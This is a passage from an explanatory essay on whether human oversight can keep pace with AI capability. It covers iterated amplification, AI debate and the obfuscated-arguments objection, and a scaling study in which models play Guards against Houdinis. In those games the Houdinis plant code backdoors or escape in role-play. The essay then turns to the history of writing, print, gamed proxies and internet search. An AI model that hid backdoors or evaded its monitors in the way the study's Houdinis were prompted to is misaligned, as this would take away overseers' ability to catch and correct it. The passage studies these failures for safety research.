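In the last column, people end up judging eight times as well as they once did, but they are still falling behind, with less than half the judgement the work requires.

A head start postpones this. Suppose people begin with twice the judgement they need, and a is 0.5 while b is 0.7. The ratio of judgement to need is divided by C to the power 0.2, so the surplus lasts until capability has grown 32-fold, or five doublings. An observer who checked after three doublings would find people coping well and might conclude the problem had been exaggerated.

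Capability has no known natural unit, but the comparison doesn't depend on one. If every value of C were squared, both exponents would halve and the larger one would still be larger. Judgement and need do have to be in the same unit. For example, judgement could be measured by the difficulty of the hardest fault a reviewer can find, and need by the difficulty of the hardest fault that matters.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that b is 1 if speed grows in proportion to capability and each review takes the same effort. If a machine changes the world eight times as fast, people have to review it eight times as often to keep the same guarantee. To keep up, assistance would have to reduce the effort each review takes at the same rate.

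The exponents need not stay constant, and the model leaves out whether people's corrections take effect.

### Why judging might stay easy, and for what

The main reason to expect a small b is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Nobody knows a practical way to find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors to check them. This check is equally easy however capable the system that found the factors, so b is close to zero for work like this. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions they can check quickly NP, and the class they can solve quickly P. Most believe NP is larger, though nobody has proved it.

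Value-laden goals seldom come with such a check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Waiting to see which works better would take about ten years per data point. Judging the designs now means forecasting demand, cost and delays, then deciding how to weigh convenience for one district against disruption in another and what risks the city should accept. A more capable planner could propose designs whose consequences are larger, later and further from anything residents have formed a view on. That would make b large, although nobody has measured it. The factual parts of the question may still be easy to check, so one decision can combine parts with low b and parts with high b.

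### Iterated amplification

Before he published his pessimistic scenario in 2019, Christiano co-wrote two proposals for raising *a*. Both are forms of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people evaluate AI work that they could not evaluate alone. One of them, iterated amplification, trains a model, *X*, to answer questions that its human teacher could not answer unaided.

1. The teacher takes a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of X answer these, and the teacher combines the answers into one.
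2. A second model learns to imitate how the teacher chooses subquestions and combines answers, since a person's time is expensive.
3. The imitator and X together answer a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains on those questions and answers until it can give a similar answer directly, without the team.

The four processes run in parallel and repeat. At first X answers at random, and the teacher has to work out the answers alone. Once X has learned the simple answers, the teacher can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. In the transport example, one copy of X might compare the likely construction costs of the two designs while another looks for groups of passengers that a design would serve badly. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the teacher.

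The approach depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because X could still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one. Christiano and colleagues support the assumption by pointing out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of X would have no internal politics.

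Their experiments tested the training loop but not that assumption. The five tasks were small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a fixed program broke them up in place of the teacher. X learned nearly as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed only tens of thousands of worked examples of how to divide a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can break up real problems. The results do suggest a difficulty with long chains. Each extra level of division made the team slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because one answer depends on several others all being right.

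Value judgements enter when the teacher combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these judgements along with everything else, and eventually help combine the answers. X would then learn the teacher's way of weighing them, good or bad. A teacher who habitually forgot the passengers in one district would train a very capable system that also left them out.

### Debate

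In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. In one example, the systems, called Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance, but only has to follow the one line of argument that two strong opponents choose to dispute.

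The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting primes shows how this could let a weak judge supervise a much stronger system. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^20, or about a million. The judge can't count them. Alice also has to say how many are in each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those figures is false too. Bob identifies a false one, and Alice has to split that half. After twenty splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

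Irving and colleagues show that a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE includes all of NP and contains every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The judge can then settle harder questions as the debaters get stronger, so *a* in the growth model could be large.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test in which a machine judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4 per cent if not. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and the judge had no prior opinion about the answer.

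Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. They think debate works above some threshold of judging ability and may not work below it, and they don't know whether people are above it. They acknowledge that someone could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it would move people away from mistaken moral views. Experimenters have since tested debate and similar methods with human judges, mostly on questions with known answers.

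### The obfuscated-arguments objection

Bob can win the argument about primes only because he can count primes too. If he knew that Alice's total was wrong but couldn't tell which half contained the error, he would have to guess which half to challenge.

The obfuscated-arguments objection is that an argument can be wrong without the opposing debater being able to show where. Suppose Alice presents an argument with a hundred steps, each of which looks 99 per cent certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37 per cent, so Bob is right to distrust the conclusion. But he can't find the faulty step, perhaps Alice can't either, and any step he attacks will probably turn out to be fine. The judge can't tell this debate from one in which Alice's long argument is sound. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, but in such cases it is easier.

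The objection grew out of debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions, organised by Beth Barnes and Christiano. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes these debates and suggests letting judges give probabilities, so that they can report low confidence when a debate hasn't helped them decide. As a last resort, judges could favour a side only if it has proved its case. Either rule protects people from confident mistakes but leaves more questions unanswered. If those are mainly the questions that need long arguments, the value of a stays small for the work that is hardest to judge.

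*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that in the original debate scheme, an honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, which can double with each small increase in the size of the problem. In the paper's new protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly, and can win even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. This is a theorem about idealised computations, and it may not be possible to make an honest argument about transport policy that short. The same three researchers returned to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

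### Fitted curves for oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as both the overseer and the system it oversees become more capable. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They used the results to give each model a chess-style Elo rating in each role, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

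They expected each curve to be flat while models are too weak to play at all, then to slope in a straight line, then to be flat again once further ability brings no benefit. They call this shape a double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks. It fitted a simple counting game fairly well, with performance levelling off once the models had found the perfect strategy. In each of the four oversight games, they concentrated on the sloped part of the curve.

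The Guards' slope corresponds to a and the Houdinis' slope to b if we define C to rise tenfold with every 400 points of general rating. If a Guard gains m points in the game for each general point, its odds against a fixed opponent then grow as C to the power m. When both sides improve together, oversight gets easier if the Guards' slope is steeper than the Houdinis'.

| Game | The Guard's task | Guards' slope | Houdinis' slope | Estimated success, 400-point gap |
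|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one killer | Steeper | Rising | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Rising | About flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-play | Rising | About flat | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, extra capability helped the overseer more than its opponent. The exception was Backdoor Code, where the attacker's slope was steep because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked at all. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard, so Engels and colleagues were measuring improvement in programming more than in deception. In debate, judges barely improved with general ability on BoolQ, one of the four datasets. Each dataset supplied only 20 questions.

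The success rates in the last column are low even where the Guard's slope is steeper, because the Guard starts 400 points behind. The debate rate is hardly better than a coin toss. All four rates are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that they would not level off. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

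No people took part as overseers. Engels and colleagues define scalable oversight as weaker AI systems monitoring stronger ones, so their slopes describe the assistant, not the person who relies on it. The researchers prompted the Houdinis to deceive, and a system that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. Most of the games also had a factual basis for deciding who had won, such as whether a program contained a backdoor, though in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. None of the games required a Guard to notice that a system was openly and competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is what correcting a value-laden proxy requires.

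The last column already allows for what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In one of their illustrations, both slopes are 1, the target is 500 points ahead in general ability, and it is 300 points better at evading than the first Guard is at catching. Their formula gives a 15 per cent chance of success with one step, 18 per cent with two and 16 per cent with three. If the game favours the Houdini even at equal general ability, extra steps don't help.

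Oversight also has to work each time developers build a new system. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this with a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to half, assuming that a single failure is permanent. If each round of oversight had a 90 per cent chance of success, far above any of their estimates, the chance that every round had succeeded would fall below half at the seventh round.

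## The historical record of writing, paper and print

Nobody has measured how fast AI improves people's judgement, or how fast it makes judging harder. Writing and print did both over a much longer period. They helped people reason and correct one another, but also gave rulers and managers new numerical targets. How far the comparison holds for AI is a separate question, but the historical record shows how long the benefits took to arrive and what else people needed to get them.

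### Marks on paper as an aid to reasoning

To multiply 347 by 86 on paper, a person multiplies 347 by 6 and writes 2,082, multiplies 347 by 80 and writes 27,760 underneath, then adds the two rows to get 29,842. No step requires thinking about more than two digits and a carry. For the first row, the person starts with 7 × 6 = 42, writes 2 and carries 4, then works out 4 × 6 plus 4.

Someone doing the same sum in their head has to remember eight digits (347, the 8 still to multiply by and the 2,082 already found) while working out the five digits of 27,760. Most adults can repeat back only about seven digits, even with nothing else to do. Paper removes most of the remembering, though it doesn't make anyone better at multiplying single digits.

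Written working also makes errors easier to find. Suppose a clerk multiplying 347 by 86 writes 2,072 instead of 2,082 in the first row and so gets 29,832. A colleague who gets 29,842 can compare the rows and find the slip, whereas two people who had worked in their heads would know only that they disagreed. A quicker check is "casting out nines", which means adding up a number's digits repeatedly until one digit is left. Here 347 and 86 each give 5, and 5 × 5 is 25, which gives 7. The right answer also gives 7, while the clerk's gives 6. This takes far less effort than the multiplication, but it misses swapped digits, because 29,824 also gives 7.

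How much paper helps depends on the notation. In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1993) ask why 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII when the numbers are the same. They explain the difference by how much a reader can see on the page and how much he has to remember. In 447, the shape of the middle digit means four and its position means tens. Because the position is visible, the reader doesn't have to memorise a separate sign for forty. The ancient Greeks wrote 300 as a single letter, so a reader had to remember that its shape meant both three and hundreds. The Egyptians repeated the sign for ten to write larger numbers of tens, so a reader could count the signs but had to remember that each one meant ten.

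The size of the base matters too, because a larger base makes numerals shorter but gives people more to learn. The times table for base 20 has four times as many entries as the one for base 10. At the other extreme, someone who uses one stone for each unit needs no table but needs 447 stones to represent 447.

People whose numerals were awkward for arithmetic often calculated with counters on a board and wrote down only the result. The board relieved their memory much as paper would have, but each move erased the previous position, so nobody could go back over the steps or send them to a stranger. A lasting record is more important than help with memory for correcting other people's reasoning.

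### Plato's complaint

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the invention of writing, which the philosopher Appiah (2025) retells in *The Age of De-Skilling*. The Egyptian god Thoth offers writing to King Thamus as a recipe for memory and wisdom. The king expects people to grow forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and to mistake the appearance of understanding for the real thing. Socrates agrees and adds that written words can't answer a reader's questions and that the author isn't there to correct a misreading.

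The king was largely right about memory, and his warning is an early description of deskilling. Appiah mentions bards who memorised whole epics and griots, the West African oral historians, who could recite centuries of genealogy. Few people in literate societies can do anything similar. But a reader who remembers less can still consult far more in a library than any bard could recite.

The warning about false wisdom is harder to dismiss. People talking with Socrates had to answer him, and their answers soon revealed what they hadn't understood, whereas a reader can agree with every page and never discover those gaps. The psychologists Scribner and Cole (1978) point out in *Literacy without Schooling* that Plato also distrusted an education based only on oral recitation in the manner of Homer. He wanted cross-examination, which neither reciting a poem nor reading a scroll requires.

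The objection that texts can't answer their readers looks weakest in hindsight, because other people can write replies that also last. Appiah credits writing with opening up commentary, jurisprudence, reliable history and science, all of which involve long disputes with earlier texts. But people had to develop those practices, and a lone reader with a single scroll had none of them.

### The claim that literacy changed thought

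In 1963 the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt published "The Consequences of Literacy", an essay that started decades of argument. As Cole and Cole (2006) explain in *Rethinking the Goody Myth*, Goody and Watt reasoned that people in a society without writing pass on their traditions in conversation, and over time drop whatever no longer matters to them. They rarely notice the change, because they have no older version to compare it with.

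One of Goody and Watt's examples comes from the Gonja of northern Ghana. Around 1900 the Gonja said the founder of their state had seven sons, who had ruled its seven divisions, and someone wrote this down. Two of the divisions later disappeared. Sixty years after the first account, people said the founder had five sons. Nobody had set out to lie, and the change would have gone unnoticed without the written version.

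Goody and Watt suggested that widespread reading had important effects on thought in Athens in the sixth and fifth centuries BC, partly because people could compare accounts and start to doubt them. Walter Ong, a scholar of oral and written culture, made a bolder claim, calling writing "a technology that restructures thought". In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave logical puzzles to people in Central Asia. Herders who couldn't read tended to reason from their own practical experience, while newly literate workers on collective farms were more willing to reason from the words of the puzzle alone.

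Cole and Cole show that Goody repeatedly denied believing that literacy transforms any society it reaches, though critics often attribute that view to him. His 1968 collection included an essay by Kathleen Gough, who used evidence from China and India to show that scripts without an alphabet could spread very widely, and that literacy need not bring democracy or scepticism towards authority. Goody accepted the correction and described literacy as a necessary but not sufficient cause of the changes. He also noted that book owners sometimes kept their books secret to protect their power.

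The psychological claim was difficult to test because in most countries literacy goes together with schooling, age and special status, as Smith (1978) notes in *An Ethnography of Literacy in A Vai Town*. Luria's literate workers had also been to school and joined a new kind of farm, so any of these changes could have affected how they handled his puzzles.

### What the Vai study found

Scribner and Cole were able to study literacy separately from schooling among the Vai of north-western Liberia, who had invented their own syllabic script about 150 years earlier. The researchers reported that between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read the script, and that they had learned it without schools or professional teachers. Some Vai had also learned Arabic in Qur'anic schools or English in Western-style ones. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare men who read Vai but had never been to school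 with neighbours who couldn't read at all.

They began by giving more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, which included memorising lists, drawing conclusions from syllogisms and sorting shapes in several different ways. Readers of Vai did no better than their neighbours, which counts against the idea that learning to read makes thought more abstract. People with more years of schooling scored higher, but Vai literacy did not bring the same gains. Cole and Cole later allowed one exception, a gain in sorting shapes by more than one feature.

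Researchers next tested whether readers understood language itself better. Literate Vai were slightly better at some tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but not at most of them. People who did well on one of these tests were hardly more likely to do well on another, so it is doubtful that the tests measured a single ability.

After a year of this, Scribner and Cole changed their approach and looked at what the Vai did with their script. Men wrote and received between one and forty letters a month. They also kept business ledgers and recorded who had brought which gifts to a funeral, because the family had to return them. A letter writer has to tell an absent reader everything they need to know, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Literate men gave far more information than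 the others, both face to face and in a dictated letter. They nearly always began by explaining what kind of game it was, just as a good Vai letter begins by stating its subject.

Another test drew on the difficulty of reading the script, which has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone. Readers say strings of syllables aloud, in different ways, until they recognise words. The researchers therefore played recordings of sentences broken into separate syllables. Experienced readers understood these much better than anyone else, but they had no advantage when the recordings kept whole words together.

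Practice with the script gave people skills they could use in speech, but the skills were narrow. On every test, some people who couldn't read also scored highly.

These results are good evidence against the idea that learning to read is enough to make people more logical, but much weaker evidence about what a literate society can achieve. Vai readers had few uses for their script, and it didn't give them access to a large body of knowledge beyond what they could learn by word of mouth. Scribner and Cole themselves expected broader effects where people use writing for more varied purposes, such as analysing texts critically.

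In 1987, Goody argued that psychological tests detect the short-term effects of literacy on individuals, while its larger effects build up over generations as people invent written lists, tables and rules and pass them on. Cole and Cole reply that he separated these effects too sharply, since taking a test is itself a cultural practice that people learn largely at school. But they agree that literacy's effects depend on what a society does with writing.

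*Does reading make you smarter?* raises another complaint, that the most extreme interpretations of the Vai study spread through the literature without any new data and discouraged further research. The article recommends studying the question within literate societies, where researchers can test many more people. However, people who read a great deal may differ from others in many other ways, which weakens such comparisons.

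Another limit is that most of the Vai tests measured what people could do without their notes. That is the right way to test whether writing changes the mind, but it doesn't measure how much writing amplifies judgement. A man with a written list of funeral gifts can work out years later what his family owes, whatever his score on a memory test.

### Print, science and witch trials

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 of 1,811 European towns and cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds, according to Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011).

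The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print transformed science. Scribes added new errors whenever they copied a book, while a printer could issue hundreds of matching copies and correct mistakes in the next edition. Astronomers could compare rival tables of planetary positions, and readers in different countries could refer to the same page when discussing an error. Printers' workshops also brought scholars together with merchants and craftsmen.

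Adrian Johns, another historian, objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less dependable than this. Printers pirated and altered one another's works, so readers had to judge whom to trust. In Johns's account, people made print reliable through guild rules, close supervision of printers and bodies such as the Royal Society of London. Even then, people could still disagree about which edition was authentic. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the star catalogue of the astronomer John Flamsteed against his wishes. Flamsteed later obtained about 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents.

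Johns's objection changes the explanation for print's benefit, not the benefit itself. Cheap copies make it easier to compare sources, but somebody still has to compare them and be willing to report what they find. The first scientific journals, which made this a regular activity, appeared in 1665, more than two centuries after Gutenberg's press.

Printing also made errors easier to spread. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published the *Malleus maleficarum*, a manual for identifying and convicting witches. Printers issued thirteen more editions by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620. Kramer included an approval from Cologne's theologians and a papal bull, so the book appeared to have passed expert review. He also encouraged judges to use torture and accept hearsay. A confession is a proxy for guilt, but torture makes both innocent and guilty people more likely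 to confess. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

Print's contribution to the witch trials is uncertain. Across 553 cities in central Europe, a city's odds of starting trials were about 30 per cent higher if printers had issued nearly three editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years instead of one. But cities near the book's printers were no more likely to start trials than distant ones, which weakens the case that reading it persuaded local magistrates. The number of editions is also a crude measure, because nobody knows how many copies reached each city.

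Cities were more likely to start trials if their neighbours had done so, and local institutions made a large difference. Members of the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns, had 82 per cent lower odds of starting trials than other cities. Free and imperial cities largely governed themselves but had almost six times the odds, so self-government didn't protect people from bad evidence.

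Critics of the trials could use the press too. The physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on them in 1563, and in 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee argued that torture could make anyone confess. But judges in Würzburg and Bamberg did not have to answer Weyer, and some of the worst persecutions took place there in the late 1620s, more than sixty years after his book appeared.

Martin Luther's criticism of the Catholic Church had much faster effects. In 1517 he complained that people who bought indulgences, certificates that remitted punishment for sin, trusted the certificate instead of repenting. Printers in Mainz were producing these certificates by 1455. Luther soon had powerful protectors, and printers spread his writings quickly. Rubin (2015) estimates that cities in the Holy Roman Empire with a press by 1500 were 19 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560. The effect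 weakened over time, so print seems to have mattered more for starting the Reformation than for sustaining it. Catholics and Protestants disagreed about whether the Reformation was a correction or a disaster, and neither side could settle that by checking the facts.

### The economic benefits of print

The best measurements of print's benefits are of city growth, which is a rough proxy for prosperity and doesn't measure judgement. Dittmar found that between 1500 and 1600, cities that had acquired a press in the 1400s grew 60 per cent faster than otherwise similar cities. The cities with presses had no clear advantage before that.

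The table uses Dittmar's estimates for 202 cities with population figures for every century. A value of 1.40 means that the population of cities with an early press grew over the century by a factor 40 per cent larger than that of other cities, with the 1300s as the baseline.

| Period | All cities | Ports | Cities without a port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| 1500–1600 | 1.40 | 4.01 | 1.11 |
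| 1600–1700 | 1.14 | 2.08 | 0.99 |
| 1700–1800 | 1.21 | 2.32 | 1.00 |

Across all cities, only the figure for 1500–1600 is statistically distinguishable from no effect. The advantage was concentrated in ports, but the sample has only 16 ports with an early press and 29 without.

Dittmar attributes the pattern to what merchants learned from books. The first known printed mathematics textbook, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, taught young men the calculations they would need in trade. Printers produced hundreds of business manuals between 1480 and 1550, and merchants in ports had the most use for them. Books were also expensive to transport. Sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, so it helped to live near a press.

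Printers chose where to settle, which makes it hard to prove that their presses caused the growth. Dittmar therefore uses a city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it would get a press early. Economic historians have since questioned this kind of method. When they studied Protestantism using distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, they got much the same results by measuring distance from other cities instead. The estimates for print may therefore partly reflect other differences between regions.

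Even if the city figures are right, economists have found no effect of the press on national productivity or income per person. People also used print to promote religious conflict, which may have offset some of the gains. For example, Leiden, a printing centre in the Netherlands, lost a third of its people after a Spanish siege in the 1570s.

Competition may have helped people benefit from print. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* follows more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When an owner died, that firm's output fell sharply, but new firms entered the city's market and competition increased for a long time afterwards. An author whom one printer turned away then had more printers to try.

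### Paper as a source of proxies

Officials used writing to count things long before anyone printed an arithmetic book. The Wilson Quarterly, an American magazine, illustrates an article on literacy with Egyptian scribes tallying a wheat harvest around 1400 BC. Archaeologists once thought early writing did little more than extend the power of rulers, but some now argue that its effects were much more varied. A written tally let an official manage a harvest without seeing it, though the official then depended on the tally being right.

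Merchants developed double-entry bookkeeping as a partial safeguard, and Luca Pacioli first described it in print in 1494. A merchant records every transaction twice. If he buys cloth for 100 ducats, he adds 100 to his cloth account and takes 100 from his cash account. If a clerk writes 10 instead of 100 in one of these places, the totals won't match and the merchant will know to look for a mistake. But if the clerk invents a sale of 300 ducats to a customer who doesn't exist and enters it in both places, the books will still balance, and someone has to look for the customer to discover the fraud.

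Kings and landowners employed auditors to examine their stewards' accounts long before outside investors had a general right to the same protection. Britain began requiring registered companies to appoint auditors in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900.

Some figures mislead people even when every entry is accurate. The political scientist James C. Scott gives several examples in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From 1798 the French government taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count these from the street and larger houses usually had more of them. People then built houses with fewer openings. The government could make up the lost revenue by raising the rate, but Scott writes that the dark, airless houses harmed the health of country people for more than a century.

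Scott's best-known case is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters who wanted a steady supply of timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew very well, but later generations grew more slowly because the foresters had cleared away plants and animals that had kept the soil fertile. The damage took about a century to become obvious. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of loss when a proxy leaves something out, but here the omission eventually reduced the timber yield as well.

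Tying money to target figures made the problem worse. From 1862 the government paid English elementary schools partly by results, and a school lost 2 shillings and 8 pence for each basic subject a child failed. By 1867 Matthew Arnold, the poet and school inspector, was reporting that teachers could get children through the examinations without teaching them to read, write or calculate properly. Some children learned the reading book by heart. Arnold understood this effect, later called Goodhart's law, because he met the children and could ask them to read something else.

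### Whether criticism kept up

Printing official figures sometimes let critics find errors in them. The United States census of 1840 recorded very high rates of insanity among free Black people in the northern states, and defenders of slavery used the figures to argue that freedom drove Black people mad. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor, compared the published tables and found towns listed as having more insane Black residents than Black residents in total. Census takers had apparently entered some white patients in the wrong column. The American Statistical Association asked Congress for a correction in 1844, but the government never withdrew the figures.

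Critics could achieve more when they had money and official standing. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when powerful outsiders don't trust their judgement. From 1936, the US Army Corps of Engineers had to show that the benefits of its flood-control projects exceeded their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies had analysts who could challenge its calculations, but a family that didn't want to leave its farm had no comparable team. The agencies spent years trying to agree on common methods. The rules made it harder for engineers to favour a project simply because a politician wanted it, but they also encouraged everyone to argue about effects that could be priced.

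The delays varied a great deal.

| Measure or method | In use from | A prominent criticism | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed indulgences | about 1455 | 1517 | The Pope banned their sale in 1567 |
| Witch trials on the *Malleus* model | 1487 | 1563 | Trials became rare only in the eighteenth century |
| US census figures on insanity | 1841 | 1842 | The government never withdrew them |
| English school payments by results | 1862 | 1867 | The government abandoned them in the 1890s |

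Critics took decades to publish a prominent attack in the two older cases, but five years or less in the two nineteenth-century cases, where published statistics and regular inspection helped them. Official action did not speed up in the same way. English schools remained under the payment system for about three decades after Arnold described its main fault.

Four cases can't establish a trend, and these four are well known partly because somebody exposed the problem. Measures that misled people without anyone noticing can't appear in the table.

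## The record of the internet

Edward Jarvis found the errors in the 1840 census by comparing printed tables. The internet made such comparisons almost effortless, along with inventing and spreading false claims. It also gave companies a detailed record of what each user did, which they used to choose what people saw next. The effects on judgement differ between finding information, working with others and reading what a ranking system has selected, partly because each activity was guided by a different measure.

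### Finding information

Early search engines mostly matched words, so a page could rise in the results by repeating a popular term. In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described a method called PageRank, which gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. A link is a sign that somebody thought a page was worth reading, so PageRank pooled judgements that people had already made. Website owners then started buying links. In 2011 The New York Times reported that thousands of paid links on unrelated sites had helped the department store J. C. Penney reach the top of the results for words such as "dresses". The store denied arranging the links, and Google moved the store's pages down.

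Google had good reason to fix this, because people looking for a dress can see when the results are poor. Ngo's optimistic example of Google search fits such cases best. It fits less well when people search to check whether a news story is true, since a wrong answer may look as good as a right one.

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues published the four best-known experiments on search and memory. In one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled 31 per cent of them afterwards, compared with 22 per cent for those who expected it to save them. In another, participants answered trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words such as "Google", which suggested that they were already thinking about looking up the answers.

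The colour-naming result has not held up. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2018. Sparrow objected that the replicators had changed the task, for example by giving participants one number to memorise for a whole block of words instead of a new number before each word. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, corrected this, used more current words and still found no effect. His data from 89 people were five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did, though he had dropped participants over 44, which he hadn't originally planned to do. Neither team retested the finding about saved and erased statements.

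Forgetting what a computer has saved may not matter much. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people remembered more of a list of words after saving the previous list than after deleting it.

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect of internet use on memory and thinking. But it combined outcomes as different as brain scans and confidence in one's own memory, and the results ranged from a clear effect in the opposite direction to an implausibly large one. It also left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to show no effect.

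Search has a better-documented effect on how much people think they know. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher and two colleagues found that people who had searched online for explanations then rated their own knowledge more highly, even on unrelated topics. Eliseev and Marsh replicated the basic effect in four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023). People who had searched were more confident in their ability to explain things than people who had read the same explanations without searching.

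Searchers' greater confidence can be harmful because they may also learn less. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had people study for a quiz, either by searching for the material or by receiving the same material directly. Across five experiments, the searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the subject. This result fits King Thamus's warning about false wisdom fairly well.

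### Searching to check the news

Schools, charities and government agencies often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with Americans. The experiments used popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality sources, each rated by six professional fact-checkers. Participants judged whether the articles were true, with or without instructions to search first. The table shows how much searching raised the share of "true" verdicts, in percentage points.

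| Study | Comparison | Age of articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different people | Up to 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after | Up to 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3 | Same people, before and after | 3–6 months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people, before and after | Up to 72 hours, on Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5 | Different people | Up to 72 hours | +10.7 | +15.0 |

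*Not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

In every study, searching online made people more likely to believe false articles. In the second study, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had believed one changed theirs to "false or misleading". The effect was similar when people searched several months later, by which time fact-checkers might have responded.

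Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, so its overall effect depends on what share of the articles they check are false. Based on the second study's figures, searching leads people to believe more extra false articles than extra true ones when more than about 23 per cent of the articles are false. Based on the first study's figures, the threshold is about 56 per cent. Most news that people see is true, which favours searching. But people are usually advised to search when a story looks suspicious, and suspicious stories are more likely to be false.

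In the fifth study, Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results Google returned. Of the people checking a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15 per cent of those checking a true one. The results depended on the wording of the search. One false article claimed that Covid-19 rules could lead to an "engineered famine". None of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 per cent of those with both words did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so it led people to a data void, a topic on which a search engine finds few credible pages.

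People who saw only very reliable results were no more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. This is consistent with unreliable results causing the harm but doesn't prove it, because people who choose better search terms may also be better at judging articles.

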